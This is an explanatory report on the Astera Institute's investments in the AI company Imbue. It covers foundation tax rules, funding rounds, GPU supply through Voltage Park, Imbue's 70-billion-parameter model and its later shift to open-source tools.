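# The Astera Institute's Funding of the AI Company Imbue

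## Jed McCaleb, the Astera Institute and Imbue's founders before 2022

Imbue, called Generally Intelligent until September 2023, is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its largest known backer is Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire who made the largest investment when the company launched in 2022 and invested again in 2023 through the Astera Institute, a nonprofit he founded. The second investment drew attention to the relationship. Astera led a $200 million share sale that valued Imbue at more than $1 billion when it had about 20 employees and nothing to sell. One would expect a venture capital firm or a large technology company, rather than a charity, to lead such a sale.

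### McCaleb's fortune and Astera's endowment

In 2011 McCaleb began developing what became Ripple, a payments network with its own digital currency, XRP. *Forbes* reporters Konrad and Cai, who covered Imbue's 2023 funding round, describe him as a billionaire after co-founding that company. He left his active role there in 2013 and in 2014 co-founded the Stellar Development Foundation, the nonprofit behind a similar network. McCaleb was interested in AI years before Imbue existed. He gave $500,000 worth of XRP to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and joined its advisory board. In February 2018 he became a donor to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory.

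Astera, in Berkeley, is a private foundation, the legal category for a US charity that lives mainly on the money of one donor or family. Granted AI's *Astera Institute* profile dates its tax-exempt ruling to 2020. Private foundations file a public tax return every year, and ProPublica's *Astera Institute* page, part of the nonprofit newsroom's database of such returns, has these figures:

| Year | Contributions received | Spending on charitable purposes | Total assets at year-end |
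|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $353 million | $0.1 million | $352 million |
| 2021 | $1.32 billion | $24 million | $1.69 billion |
| 2022 | $131 million | $11 million | $1.74 billion |
| 2023 | none | $5 million | $2.00 billion |
| 2024 | none | $96 million | $2.62 billion |

The Astera Institute received about $1.8 billion over three years. The totals don't include donors' names, but it is fairly safe to infer that McCaleb supplied the money. The institute names him as its founder, and every tax return from 2020 to 2024 lists him as president with no salary.

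Astera's growth after 2022 presumably came from a rise in the value of its holdings. It received no contributions in 2023 or 2024, and although it spent $34 million more than it earned in 2024, its net assets rose by $617 million that year. For a company hoping for a patient shareholder, Astera's wealth is at least as relevant as its legal form. Astera did not buy the entire $200 million round, but even if it had, the purchase would have been about a tenth of its assets at the end of 2023, and it could have lost all of that money and kept operating.

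### Why a foundation can wait longer than a venture fund

A venture capital fund is a partnership with an end date. Pension funds, university endowments and rich families commit money to it, and the firm that runs it buys shares in young companies, mostly during the first few years. The firm then has to turn those shares back into cash for its investors, usually within about ten years of the fund's start. In practice, this means the startup is bought or lists on a stock exchange. A company that takes money in the fund's fourth year therefore has around six years to do one or the other.

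The pressure on the company begins long before year ten. Venture firms raise a new fund every few years, based on how the last one is doing, and a startup whose valuation hasn't risen doesn't help them. Since most startups return little or nothing, a fund also depends on a few that return many times what it paid. A sound business that covers its costs but grows slowly is therefore of little use to it. A partner on the startup's board has good reason to ask early about sales and the next round of funding. Research that might lead to a product at some unknown date fits this schedule badly.

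A foundation has no outside investors to repay and no date on which it must sell. According to Konrad and Cai, Imbue's founders say a nonprofit can therefore be more patient about when a company starts to earn money. They are right about the legal position, but a foundation is not obliged to wait. If its managers lose confidence, they can decline to put in more money, just as a venture firm can, and an AI company with large computing bills may need more funding within two or three years.

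### The limits on a foundation

Foundations also face constraints that venture funds do not. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces these constraints mostly through penalty taxes.

A private foundation must spend a certain amount on charitable purposes each year, grants included. The calculation starts with what the IRS calls the *minimum investment return*, which is 5 percent of the market value of the foundation's assets, after subtracting any debt it took on to buy them. Assets that it uses for its charitable work are not counted. Under the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that pays out too little owes 30 percent of the shortfall for each year it remains, and another 100 percent if the foundation has not made it up within 90 days of an official notice. A foundation can carry surplus payouts forward for five years and can set money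 aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

This is a small burden on long-term holdings. Startup shares worth $100 million, held as an ordinary investment, add $5 million to the yearly requirement and normally produce no cash to meet it. The effect on Astera would have been minor, since it received $59 million in dividends alone in 2023.

The payout rule may not have bound Astera every year. Grantable, a grants database that draws on the same tax returns, lists a required payout of $125.8 million for 2024 but none for 2022 or 2023. Astera may have qualified in those earlier years as an operating foundation, which spends mainly on programs it runs itself. Such foundations owe no tax on undistributed income, according to the IRS's *Request for private operating foundation classification under IRC 4942(j)(3)*. Astera did employ its own researchers, which is consistent with that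 status, but a foundation has to pass several numerical tests to qualify, and the blank entries do not establish that Astera passed them.

A foundation also may not make "jeopardizing" investments, which the IRS's *Private foundation* guidance describes as those that show a lack of reasonable business care and prudence in providing for the foundation's financial needs. This rule does not by itself prevent a foundation from buying shares in a company without revenue. The IRS rules out no category of investment as such, and the practices it singles out for close scrutiny, such as short selling, commodity futures and trading on borrowed money, do not include buying startup shares. It judges each investment in the context of the whole portfolio and as of the day the foundation made it, so a later loss does not turn a careful decision into a violation. A foundation that breaks the rule owes a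 tax of 10 percent of the amount it invested.

The limit on ownership is the constraint most relevant to Imbue. According to the IRS, Congress introduced it in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving their shares into their own foundation. Under the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation and its insiders together may hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The tax on any excess is 10 percent of its value, rising to 200 percent if the foundation still has not sold it. The IRS's list of insiders, legally called "disqualified persons", includes a foundation's substantial contributors, its managers, their families, and companies in which these people hold more than 35 percent of the votes.

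McCaleb is almost certainly an insider on the second ground because he is Astera's president, and on the first as well if he is its donor, as presumed. Any shares he bought in his own name would therefore count against Astera's allowance. If he personally held 8 percent of the votes in a company, for example, Astera could hold up to 12 percent.

The ceiling has exceptions. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, it rises to 35 percent where outsiders have effective control of the company, which could well be true of a startup run by its founders. In the example, Astera's share could then go up to 27 percent. A foundation can also hold nonvoting stock without a fixed limit, as long as the insiders' own votes stay under the same ceiling. So the rule restricts a foundation's formal power over a company much more than the amount it can invest. A backer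 can still have a great deal of informal influence because it might pay for the next round.

### Program-related and endowment investments

How these limits apply depends on why the foundation invests. All of the rules above apply to endowment investments, which a foundation makes to grow its assets. A program-related investment is a loan or share purchase that directly serves the foundation's charitable purpose. The IRS requires that the charitable purpose be the primary one, that earning income or capital gains not be a significant purpose, and that lobbying or electioneering not be a purpose at all. Whether an investment meets the second requirement depends partly on whether investors who cared only about profit would probably have accepted the same terms.

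Two examples in the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* guidance illustrate which investments qualify as program-related. In the first, a foundation buys $100,000 of a company's common stock and later spends the dividends on charity. This does not qualify, because only the proceeds serve the charitable purpose, not the investment itself. In the second, a foundation buys stock in a drug company so that the company will develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries. The company must sell them the vaccine at a price they can afford and publish its research results, and commercial investors would have found the expected return too low. This purchase qualifies, even though the company may sell the vaccine to everyone else at the market price.

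Program-related investments are exempt from the rule on jeopardizing investments. The 20 percent ceiling does not apply to them either, because the IRS does not treat them as holdings in a "business enterprise". They can also count toward the yearly payout; the IRS cites a 1978 ruling under which low-interest loans to blind people starting businesses counted. Astera has since played down the distinction, describing grants and investments "as a continuum" on the Astera Institute's *Astera Foundation* page, but the two kinds of investment remain separate for tax purposes.

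Astera's tax returns give some evidence of which kind of investment it was making. If program-related share purchases count toward the payout as those loans did, a large one should raise a foundation's qualifying distributions (the spending that counts toward the payout) well above its ordinary charitable spending. Grantable puts Astera's qualifying distributions in 2023 at $5.4 million, only about $75,000 more than the charitable spending that ProPublica shows. In 2024 the difference was about $1.1 million. Both differences are too small to include a program-related investment of tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that Astera booked whatever it itself paid for Imbue shares in those years as an endowment investment. McCaleb's remark to Konrad and Cai that he wanted "venture-style" returns in the long run also suggests this. The evidence for 2022 is less clear, because the difference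 that year was about $49 million, which could include program-related investments but could equally be equipment or money set aside for a project.

### The Archive and Sourceress

McCaleb had known Imbue's founders, Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht, for years before the company existed. Qiu and Albrecht met at a conference at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2014. Qiu worked at the file-storage company Dropbox, where she became the first chief of staff to its chief executive, Drew Houston. Albrecht had been chief technology officer of several startups. According to Konrad and Cai, whose account is the main source for this period, Qiu and Albrecht met McCaleb "nearly a decade" before the 2023 round, at a San Francisco party hosted by Greg Brockman, who left the payments company Stripe around that time to co-found OpenAI. That puts the meeting in about 2014 or 2015.

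Qiu and Albrecht set up The Archive, a group house near Dolores Park for startup founders and AI researchers. Several housemates went to work at OpenAI, and McCaleb became a regular visitor. Qiu and Albrecht occasionally talked with him about starting their own AI laboratory, but it seemed too early, and Qiu recalled that abandoning what they had already built seemed "a little too crazy".

McCaleb's earlier relationship with the founders makes it harder to tell how much Astera's nonprofit status mattered. If he later proved more patient than a venture firm would have been, one reason may be that Astera is a foundation and has no fund deadline, though a rich friend investing his own money would have none either. Another reason is that he had known the founders for at least five years, shared their interest and had heard the idea long before anyone asked him to fund it.

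By then the founders had built a recruiting company, Sourceress, which used machine learning to find talented people who were not looking for a job and persuade them to apply for one. It was their second venture together, after the virtual-reality hardware startup Ember, which never got off the ground. Sourceress went through the startup program Y Combinator in 2017 and then raised $3.5 million, partly from Houston and his Dropbox co-founder Arash Ferdowsi. Sales reached millions of dollars before growth slowed, and several attempts to revive it failed.

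Josh Stein, a partner at Threshold, a venture firm that had invested in Sourceress, then had what Konrad and Cai call a "mature conversation" with the founders about moving to a bigger idea. Stein said there was nothing wrong with the company as such, but that "it was clear it wasn't going to be a breakout success". Sourceress had real customers, but venture firms depend on breakout successes. Nothing suggests that Stein forced the decision on the founders, who had been thinking about an AI laboratory for years.

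Qiu and Albrecht closed Sourceress in late 2020, returned about $4 million to its investors, and let them roll part of their money into shares of the new company, Generally Intelligent. By 2023 Threshold was Imbue's only traditional investor, and Stein expected the stake to be "a very successful investment for us". Konrad and Cai do not say outright that the stake came from the rollover, but their account strongly implies it. So one conventional venture firm backed the laboratory at the start, when it had no revenue or product. This took less conviction than a new investment would have, since Threshold was choosing what to do with money left over from a company that had just closed.

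## The 2022 and 2023 investments and what each side said about them

Generally Intelligent introduced itself publicly in October 2022 with a blog post about its research and funding. According to Imbue's *Introducing Generally Intelligent*, the backers had already contributed more than $20 million. They had committed over $100 million more "in a combination of options and technical milestones", and they understood that the project had no "medium-term commercialization milestones". The company named four of the backers: McCaleb; Drew Houston, who had employed Qiu at Dropbox; Tom Brown, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3; and Jonas Schneider, a former head of robotics at OpenAI.

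### Options and milestones

Imbue had the $20 million, but whether it would get the $100 million depended on later events, and nobody has published the terms. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Milestone funding is money an investor promises in advance and releases when the company reaches agreed technical results.

Suppose, for example, that an investor buys $2 million of shares in a new laboratory at $10 each. The contract also gives the investor an option to buy another $3 million of shares at $15 within two years, and requires it to pay a further $5 million if the laboratory's software passes an agreed set of tests. The laboratory can now announce $2 million contributed and $8 million committed. If the software passes and the shares rise to $30, the laboratory collects the full $8 million, but it sells the option shares for half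 their current value. If the software fails and the shares fall to $5, the investor lets the option lapse and owes nothing more.

Investors tend to provide money on these terms only when the company could probably have raised it elsewhere. The exception would be an option that let the company sell shares to its investors at a fixed price. That would be a much firmer promise, but in startup financing the investor usually holds the option.

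Milestones also replace commercial pressure with technical pressure. A laboratory that needs a particular result to receive its next payment has a reason to work on whatever the test measures and to stick with any approach the contract mentions. Researchers would probably still prefer milestones to a sales target. How much freedom they have depends on the wording, since "build an agent that does this by June" is far stricter than "publish what you find".

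The backers had agreed to do without commercial milestones in the medium term, but they had not given up on revenue. The company described its ultimate aim as deploying human-level AI for economically useful tasks.

### Avalon and the theory of deep learning

In 2022, the company argued that existing AI systems lacked several elements of human intelligence, such as learning from other people and learning continuously from small amounts of data. It planned to give a growing range of tasks to its agents (programs that pursue goals over many steps), and to train many different designs to find out what each component contributed.

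Its main example was Avalon, a simulator for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Avalon puts an agent in a three-dimensional world where it must survive, and generates new worlds by rule so that the agent cannot succeed by memorizing one map. The first tasks included climbing, jumping and throwing, which the company regarded as foundations of animal intelligence. The company planned for later tasks to follow the stages of human cognitive development, and was already exploring spoken or written instructions.

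Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts, so the simulator's speed matters. Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, an October 2023 podcast interview with Qiu, puts Avalon at roughly 100 times the speed of Minecraft. The company released the simulator for free, with baseline agents and scores from hundreds of hours of human play, and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A free benchmark earns nothing directly, so Avalon is reasonable evidence that the company did put research before revenue in 2022.

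The other part of the program was theoretical research on optimization and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data. The company argued that just as it is hard to make safe bridges or chemical processes without the underlying theory, it will be hard to make safe and capable AI without understanding how neural networks learn.

People built lasting bridges for centuries before they had a theory of structures, which is a possible objection to the analogy. They copied designs that had stood and used far more stone than necessary. But that method relies on each bridge being much like the last and on builders surviving their failures, and neither is certain with advanced AI. The analogy was also convenient for a company with patient backers, because putting understanding first means a long period without a product.

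Avalon's results soon changed the company's direction. Qiu told Latent Space that the agents learned to climb hand over hand and to open doors with several switches and a lever, but did so inconsistently and could not manage anything higher-level. She concluded that reinforcement learning alone was "not a good vehicle for planning and reasoning". The team turned to language models that reason in words, partly because users need more control over what an agent is doing.

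The change of direction came within about a year of the launch. McCaleb accepted it and invested more. If any of the 2022 milestones concerned Avalon-type agents, the parties must have rewritten or dropped them. The new direction was also far more expensive.

### The Series B

The company announced its new name and its $200 million Series B on September 7, 2023, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini. Imbue named Astera, Nvidia, Kyle Vogt of the self-driving car company Cruise and Simon Last of the software company Notion among the investors. It later added $12 million from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the Alexa Fund, Amazon's venture arm. Imbue had a staff of about 20, so the original round came to around $10 million per employee.

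Imbue now planned to train its own language models, with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each, and to specialize them for reasoning. It would use these models to build coding agents for its own staff, which it did not then intend to turn into products. It had no public demonstration ready. Theory remained one of its five areas of work, and the company still linked it to safety. Imbue also said that its agents would reason in natural language and follow only their users' goals, and that it was developing tools to help policymakers understand proposed AI regulation.

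McCaleb attributed the size of the round to the need for computing power. "You need a bunch of money, because you need GPUs", he told Konrad and Cai, referring to the chips used to train AI models. He said Imbue could continue its research while other laboratories made rapid progress, or "make a bet here, and go for it". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Generally Intelligent's launch, so Imbue was under time pressure from its rivals even though its backer had no fund deadline. Houston, who had first seen his former employee's laboratory as something like a "science project", now thought it was "right in the fairway".

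### Patience and "venture-style" returns

Qiu and Albrecht claimed that nonprofit funders are more patient. They told Konrad and Cai that they had deliberately taken no formal meetings with venture firms for their recent funding rounds, largely because their work might take years to produce a proven commercial project. McCaleb agreed that being an outsider had some benefit, but he still wanted "venture-style" returns.

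The two positions are compatible, since the founders were talking about when the money would come back and McCaleb about how much. But McCaleb's demand becomes harder to meet the longer the investor waits. Suppose, for illustration, that "venture-style" means 25 percent a year. Starting from $1 billion, Imbue would have to be worth roughly $3 billion after five years, $9 billion after ten or $28 billion after fifteen, and more if it issued new shares along the way.

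Qiu described research and production as separate phases when Latent Space asked whether Imbue was still a laboratory or had become a startup. She did not see it as a permanent research institute, and gave Apple's ten years of developing the iPhone as an example. By her account, Apple tried to turn its first multi-touch screen into a product, but sent it back to research because the technology was not good enough. Unlike Apple, which could fund those years by selling other products, Imbue depended on its investors.

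Albrecht was more specific about timing, telling Konrad and Cai that agents like Imbue's would probably reach the mainstream in less than a decade, but not within months. A venture fund that invested early in its life could also have waited that long, but only just. The founders may have worried more about pressure from a venture firm in the first few years than about the fund's final deadline. That would be a sensible concern, but it is a weaker claim than saying that only a nonprofit could have funded the work.

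The founders did not formally approach venture firms, so there are no rejected offers to compare with Astera's. Konrad and Cai also note that startups raising hundreds of millions of dollars without revenue were not unheard-of in the AI market of 2023. Some of Imbue's other money came from companies with ordinary commercial interests, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that Imbue needed.

McCaleb said he was satisfied with the opportunity at that valuation after a private demonstration of how the founders might eventually build their agents. He said the approach ran against "99%" of the research he saw at other AI laboratories. Qiu and Albrecht said they could not yet show it publicly, so readers have to take his reasons largely on trust.

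### Doubts about the team

Several prolific AI investors told Konrad and Cai anonymously that they doubted the team had the credentials to run a serious AI laboratory. Because the investors are anonymous, it is impossible to tell whether these were fair judgments or the views of people who had missed a deal. Another investor, who knew the founders, attributed such doubts to venture capitalists' habit of collecting "baseball cards", or founders from the same few prestigious backgrounds. But this investor apparently also wondered whether commercial agents would distinguish Imbue from other well-funded laboratories in the long run.

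Qiu and Albrecht said the breadth of their staff's credentials was a strength, citing a handful of employees with academic backgrounds in AI and others from neuroscience and plasma physics. Qiu told Latent Space that a plasma physicist on the staff had built CARBS, a tool that automatically searches for good training settings, and had borrowed ideas from his old field for part of the search. CARBS is a real contribution, but it does not show that the team could train a competitive large model.

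They said Imbue did not need to beat the big laboratories. In VentureBeat's *Why the latest $1 billion AI startup doesn't want to beat OpenAI*, Albrecht said he was "quite bullish on the diversity" of AI companies and imagined an ecosystem in which different firms supply different models. This is less reassuring given McCaleb's hope for venture-style returns, which would still require Imbue's part of that ecosystem to be worth many billions of dollars.

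### Whose money it was

The 2022 announcement lists McCaleb as a backer and mentions Astera only to identify him. He may have invested his own money, or the company may have used his name to refer to his foundation. Konrad and Cai describe McCaleb as writing "an even bigger check" in 2023 but also report that Astera led that round, so their account does not settle the question.

Astera's 2022 finances do not settle the question either. Intellispect, another database of nonprofit tax returns, shows $1.08 billion under "Investments—other" at the end of that year, with no company named. It also shows a $35 million debt to an unnamed officer, director or controlling person, with no visible connection to Imbue. Imbue could account for most of the $49 million gap in Astera's 2022 payout figures only if it received far more than the "over $20 million" it had announced from all its backers.

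Accounts of Astera's role in the Series B differ slightly. Konrad and Cai report that Astera led the round, as does *Latham Advises Astera Institute on Investment in Imbue* (2023), a notice from Astera's law firm, Latham & Watkins. Imbue and Wilson Sonsini mention only Astera's "participation". Latham & Watkins also advised Nvidia, and its notice about Nvidia's investment (2023) uses the same word.

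These accounts do not conflict, because a lead investor also participates in the round and Imbue listed Astera first. The size of the legal teams also suggests that Astera led. Latham & Watkins named two lawyers who advised Nvidia and 14 who advised Astera, including specialists in tax, data privacy and antitrust. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and examines the company most closely, so it is likely to have the larger legal team.

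### What became of the $100 million

Neither Imbue nor McCaleb has said publicly what happened to the 2022 commitment. *Kanjun Qiu*, a short profile on the website of the business podcast Masters of Scale, puts Imbue's total funding at $230 million. The announced sums of $20 million, $200 million and $12 million add up to $232 million. A separate $100 million from the backers would have raised the total to about $332 million, so they almost certainly had not paid it when the profile appeared.

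The Series B most likely replaced the commitment. McCaleb was the largest backer in 2022, and 11 months later his foundation led a round twice the size of the promised sum. If the Series B did replace the commitment, up to half of the $200 million may have been money that investors had already promised on certain conditions. The private demonstration may then have served as a milestone, though nothing on record connects the two. It is also possible that the options lapsed or that some milestones remained open.

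### How large a stake Astera could have bought

Astera's share of the $200 million is also unpublished, but the valuation limits how much of Imbue Astera could have bought with it. If the $1 billion includes the new money, the limit is 20 percent (200/1,000). If $1 billion was the value before the investment, the company was worth $1.2 billion afterward and the limit is 16.7 percent (200/1,200).

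| If Astera paid | Stake if $1 billion was the value after the round | Stake if $1 billion was the value before it |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 20% | 16.7% |
| $150 million | 15% | 12.5% |
| $100 million | 10% | 8.3% |
| $50 million | 5% | 4.2% |

The top row is impossible because Nvidia, Vogt, Last and others also invested. The valuation was "over" $1 billion, so every figure is slightly too high. The purchase alone would therefore probably not have brought Astera to the 20 percent ceiling on voting stock.

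But McCaleb's own shares count toward the same ceiling. At a final value of $1 billion, each percent of the votes he held would have reduced the maximum Astera could spend on voting shares by $10 million.

Two other factors could raise Astera's share of the votes above the figures in the table. Valuations often count shares that a company has set aside for employees but not yet issued, and those shares have no votes. If they made up a tenth of the total, a 20 percent stake would carry 22.2 percent of the votes. The calculation also assumes that Astera paid the full Series B price. If Astera used an option from 2022 to buy some shares more cheaply, it would have received more of the company for the same money.

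It is also unclear how Astera classified the purchase. Its payouts point to an endowment investment, but an undated job advertisement suggests that Astera may not have separated endowment investments so sharply from program-related ones. In it, Astera called itself a private operating foundation with a $2.5 billion endowment and sought someone to run both program-related and "mission-related" investments. The second term usually means endowment money that a foundation puts into companies whose work it also favors, which would fit McCaleb's description of Imbue well. The size of the endowment suggests that the advertisement dates from 2024 or later, so it may describe a policy that Astera did not yet have when it invested.

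Astera has since given its own reason for funding slow research. In *Sharpening Astera's focus* (2026), McCaleb and Seemay Chou, a biologist who leads the foundation with him, argued that private markets often neglect risky or slow work, and listed for-profit investments among the ways to support it. They did not mention Imbue, but their argument is close to the one its founders made in 2023.

The job advertisement also says the new manager would sometimes serve as a director or board observer at portfolio companies. An observer attends board meetings without a vote. Lead investors often ask for one of these roles, but neither Astera nor Imbue has announced that Astera received a board seat, an observer seat or a veto over major decisions.

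## Computing power, products and Astera's own AI research, 2023 to 2026

McCaleb was also connected to Imbue through the company's supply of computing power. In 2023 the Navigation Fund, a second nonprofit he founded, bought about 24,000 H100s, Nvidia chips then used to train many large AI models. Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* puts the cost at roughly $500 million. Navigation placed the chips in a subsidiary, Voltage Park, which rents them to AI companies. Voltage Park operates as a business, though early reports called it a nonprofit. According to Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI*, Navigation owns all of Voltage Park and receives any profit.

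Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax returns, shows that Navigation received $1.309 billion in 2023 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages money for many donors. The listing does not name the original donor, though McCaleb is the most likely one. Grantable lists Seemay Chou, who leads Astera with McCaleb, as chair of Navigation's board in 2024, but does not list McCaleb among the officers and directors.

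When Voltage Park launched in October 2023, it said its clusters were "already serving" Imbue, while it was still preparing clusters for two other AI companies, Character.ai and Atomic AI. Astera had therefore funded a customer of a company that Navigation, another McCaleb nonprofit, owned. If Imbue paid Voltage Park out of its Series B, some of Astera's investment went to Navigation's subsidiary. Nvidia was in a similar position, since it invested in Imbue and also made the chips.

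Nobody has published what Imbue paid, so there is no evidence that it got a discount. Showing one would require a contract or invoice to compare with the public price. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives that price as $1.89 per chip per hour for startups and researchers.

Early access could have been a favor even at full price, because AI startups were waiting months for chips, according to Voltage Park. Qiu said Voltage Park had supplied Imbue "much more quickly than other providers could have". But a new supplier that needed customers for 24,000 chips would also have wanted a large customer quickly, regardless of who that customer's investors were.

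### Who owned Imbue's cluster

In September 2023 Imbue already referred to "our ~10,000 H100 cluster". That November, Dell's *Imbue to Develop Next-Generation AI Models* (2023) announced a $150 million agreement with Imbue to build a cluster of nearly 10,000 H100s in Dell servers, with Voltage Park managing the system. The Stack's *AI startup Imbue spends $150m on Dell servers* reported that the machines were running in Voltage Park's facilities. The most natural reading is that Imbue bought the servers and paid Voltage Park to house and run them.

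The price doesn't fit that reading very well. It works out to about $15,000 per chip, supposedly including the servers, while Navigation had paid about $21,000. At Navigation's rate, 10,000 H100s would have cost around $208 million, more than the whole Series B. Dell may have offered a large discount, or the agreement may have covered only part of the equipment.

Voltage Park may also have owned some or all of the machines and leased them to Imbue. It described the clusters serving Imbue as its own, and Blocks and Files' *VAST Data goes to Voltage Park* reports that its 24,000 H100s are in the same model of Dell server that Imbue used. If Imbue's chips were among them, they made up about 40 percent of Voltage Park's original stock. At the public price, $150 million would have rented 10,000 chips for about 11 months.

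It seems more likely than not that Voltage Park owned at least part of the cluster, but the companies have not said so. Ownership affects how much Imbue had left after 2023. If Imbue bought the hardware, it could resell it or rent it out once it needed fewer chips, whereas it could not recover money spent on a lease.

Voltage Park soon had other customers, more than 100 by June 2025, according to Blocks and Files. In January 2026 it merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that had advised both Astera and Nvidia on Imbue, represented Voltage Park and put the combined company's value at over $2.5 billion. Voltage Park had more than 35,000 Nvidia chips by then, and Navigation would keep a significant stake, according to a *Forbes* report summarized in ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported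 by Ripple co-founders* (2026).

*Forbes* also reported that Navigation had set up Voltage Park with a $900 million grant, compared with $500 million in earlier accounts. Whichever figure is right, Navigation most likely recorded the money as an investment in a company it owned rather than as a grant, because Grantable lists its total expenses for 2023 and 2024 as only about $44 million.

### The 70-billion-parameter model

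Imbue's main published result from the cluster came in June 2024, in a series of technical posts about a 70-billion-parameter language model. In 2023, Imbue had planned for more than 100 billion parameters. About a dozen employees did the work on a cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 computers, less than half the capacity that Imbue and Dell had announced.

Much of the effort went into getting the machines to run. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* reports that about a tenth of the computers failed to start. The network connecting the chips had been mistakenly designed as eight separate networks, so technicians had to rewire it. Even afterward, the engineers expected about 3 percent of the machines to break each week, mostly the same few repeatedly. Imbue published its scripts for finding faulty machines, although large laboratories usually keep such scripts private.

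The team trained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on multiple-choice reasoning tests. Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on those tests. This comparison favors Imbue, because nobody had tuned GPT-4o for the tests and the team did not let either model write out its reasoning before answering. Imbue acknowledged that GPT-4o could score higher than it reported.

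The comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B is fairer, since Imbue fine-tuned that model too. Imbue's model performed nearly as well after training on less than a seventh as much data, which is a respectable result for a dozen people. But Meta had already released Llama 3 for anyone to download, so a company that only needed a model of this quality could have had one for free.

Imbue must have gotten most of the cluster's value from experiments rather than from this one model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations for this model. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 4,088 of them would finish in about six days. At Voltage Park's public price, that would cost around $1.1 million, not counting restarts and failures. The team first trained thousands of smaller models, using CARBS to find settings that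 would still work at full size, and says the large run then succeeded on the first attempt.

Imbue released CARBS, cleaned-up versions of 11 public test sets, and a new set of questions about understanding code. It did not release the model because, according to Latent Space's *State of the Art*, it was an agents company and not a model provider. Still, Imbue gave away a lot of work while it had no product to sell, as one would expect of a research laboratory. This is the best evidence after Avalon that it was putting research first.

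### From internal tools to Sculptor

Around the start of October 2025, Imbue launched Sculptor, an application that lets developers run several coding agents at once, each on its own copy of the code. The company was now competing for users. Two years earlier, it had been building such agents for its own engineers and had not planned to turn them into products, though it said it hoped to offer its tools to the public "over time".

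Imbue introduced Sculptor on the technology forum Hacker News, in *Show HN*, as an interface for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the product did not need a model from Imbue. It now works with models from any provider. Training large models specialized for reasoning, the most expensive part of the 2023 plan, therefore contributed little that a Sculptor user would notice, though it may have taught the staff a good deal about evaluating code.

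Imbue's blog index also suggests that research became less prominent. It lists four posts on the 70-billion-parameter model under "Research", all from June 2024, and a podcast about the model, then nothing more under that label until February 2026. The gap covers the whole period in which Imbue built and launched Sculptor, though blog labels are a crude measure and the company may have done research it didn't publish.

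Albrecht explained what had happened in a January 2026 Imbue post, *A more radical Imbue*. In early 2025 new models and products seemed to appear daily, and the staff worried whether a research company could make something people would use. They worked late to ship Sculptor. It attracted more attention than they expected, and many people kept using it week after week despite its bugs. By the end of the year Albrecht and Qiu were burned out, and both had decided the company was copying "default startup patterns" such as feature roadmaps, performance metrics and layers of management.

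They responded by letting employees propose projects and run them with full authority. Small teams would build several open software projects instead of one product chosen by the company's leaders. Albrecht wrote that Imbue was about "so much more" than making a product and making money. He did not mention investors, either as a source of the pressure in 2025 or as an obstacle to the change in 2026.

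Imbue quickly introduced new projects, which by May 2026 included mngr, for running hundreds of coding agents in parallel; Vet, which checks their work for mistakes; and Bouncer, which filters a user's feed on the social network X. It also resumed publishing research posts, including one on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The company's home page, *Your tools should work for you, not the company that built them*, now features Bouncer, a waitlist for a personal-computing tool named Studio, and Cloud in a Bottle, which helps people run open-source software on their own servers. It does not feature Sculptor.

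None of this appears to bring in much money. When Sculptor launched, a team member wrote on Hacker News that Imbue would "probably" have paid plans someday. Imbue now describes Sculptor as free and open source, with users paying only their model provider. This fits Qiu's public arguments. In Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems* (2025), a podcast transcript, she accepted that software makers want to earn money from their software, but objected to products that capture attention and lock users in. Imbue has not said how it plans to produce the "venture-style" returns that McCaleb wanted.

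The company has stayed small. Imbue's staff page, *We build tools that put software under your control*, shows about 30 people in 2026, up from about 20 at the time of the Series B, and lists only one of them under research. Its "selected advisors and investors" include Houston, Vogt, Last, Schmidt and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but neither McCaleb nor Astera. The list still describes Vogt as the head of Cruise, a job he left in November 2023. Imbue evidently does not update it often, so the omission is not good evidence of a falling-out.

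### Astera's investment policy and its own AI research

Astera set out a fuller case for investing in companies only after it had backed Imbue. In October 2024 it hired Kyle McEneaney as its first head of strategic investments. He argued in Astera's *Welcome Kyle McEneaney, our first Head of Strategic Investments* (2024) that venture capital has adapted to software companies, which grow fast and need little equipment. He said this makes it a poor match for technologies that need years of development and hundreds of millions of dollars in plant and equipment before anyone knows whether they work, but that a foundation can take that risk.

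McEneaney also acknowledged that philanthropy, without a need for profit, has trouble measuring progress and lacks strong incentives to be efficient. Taking shares or lending money instead of making grants was supposed to restore some discipline. Astera's *Strategic Investments* argues more simply that investments, unlike grants, sometimes return money that the foundation can spend again.

Imbue would have only partly fit this policy. It did need very expensive equipment before it could know whether its approach worked. But McEneaney wanted investments to be "countercyclical", meaning in areas that others neglect, and in 2023 AI attracted more interest from investors than almost any other field. He also wanted investments to be "catalytic", meaning that they enable others to act. Nvidia, Schmidt and Amazon's Alexa Fund did invest alongside or after Astera, though they might have done so anyway.

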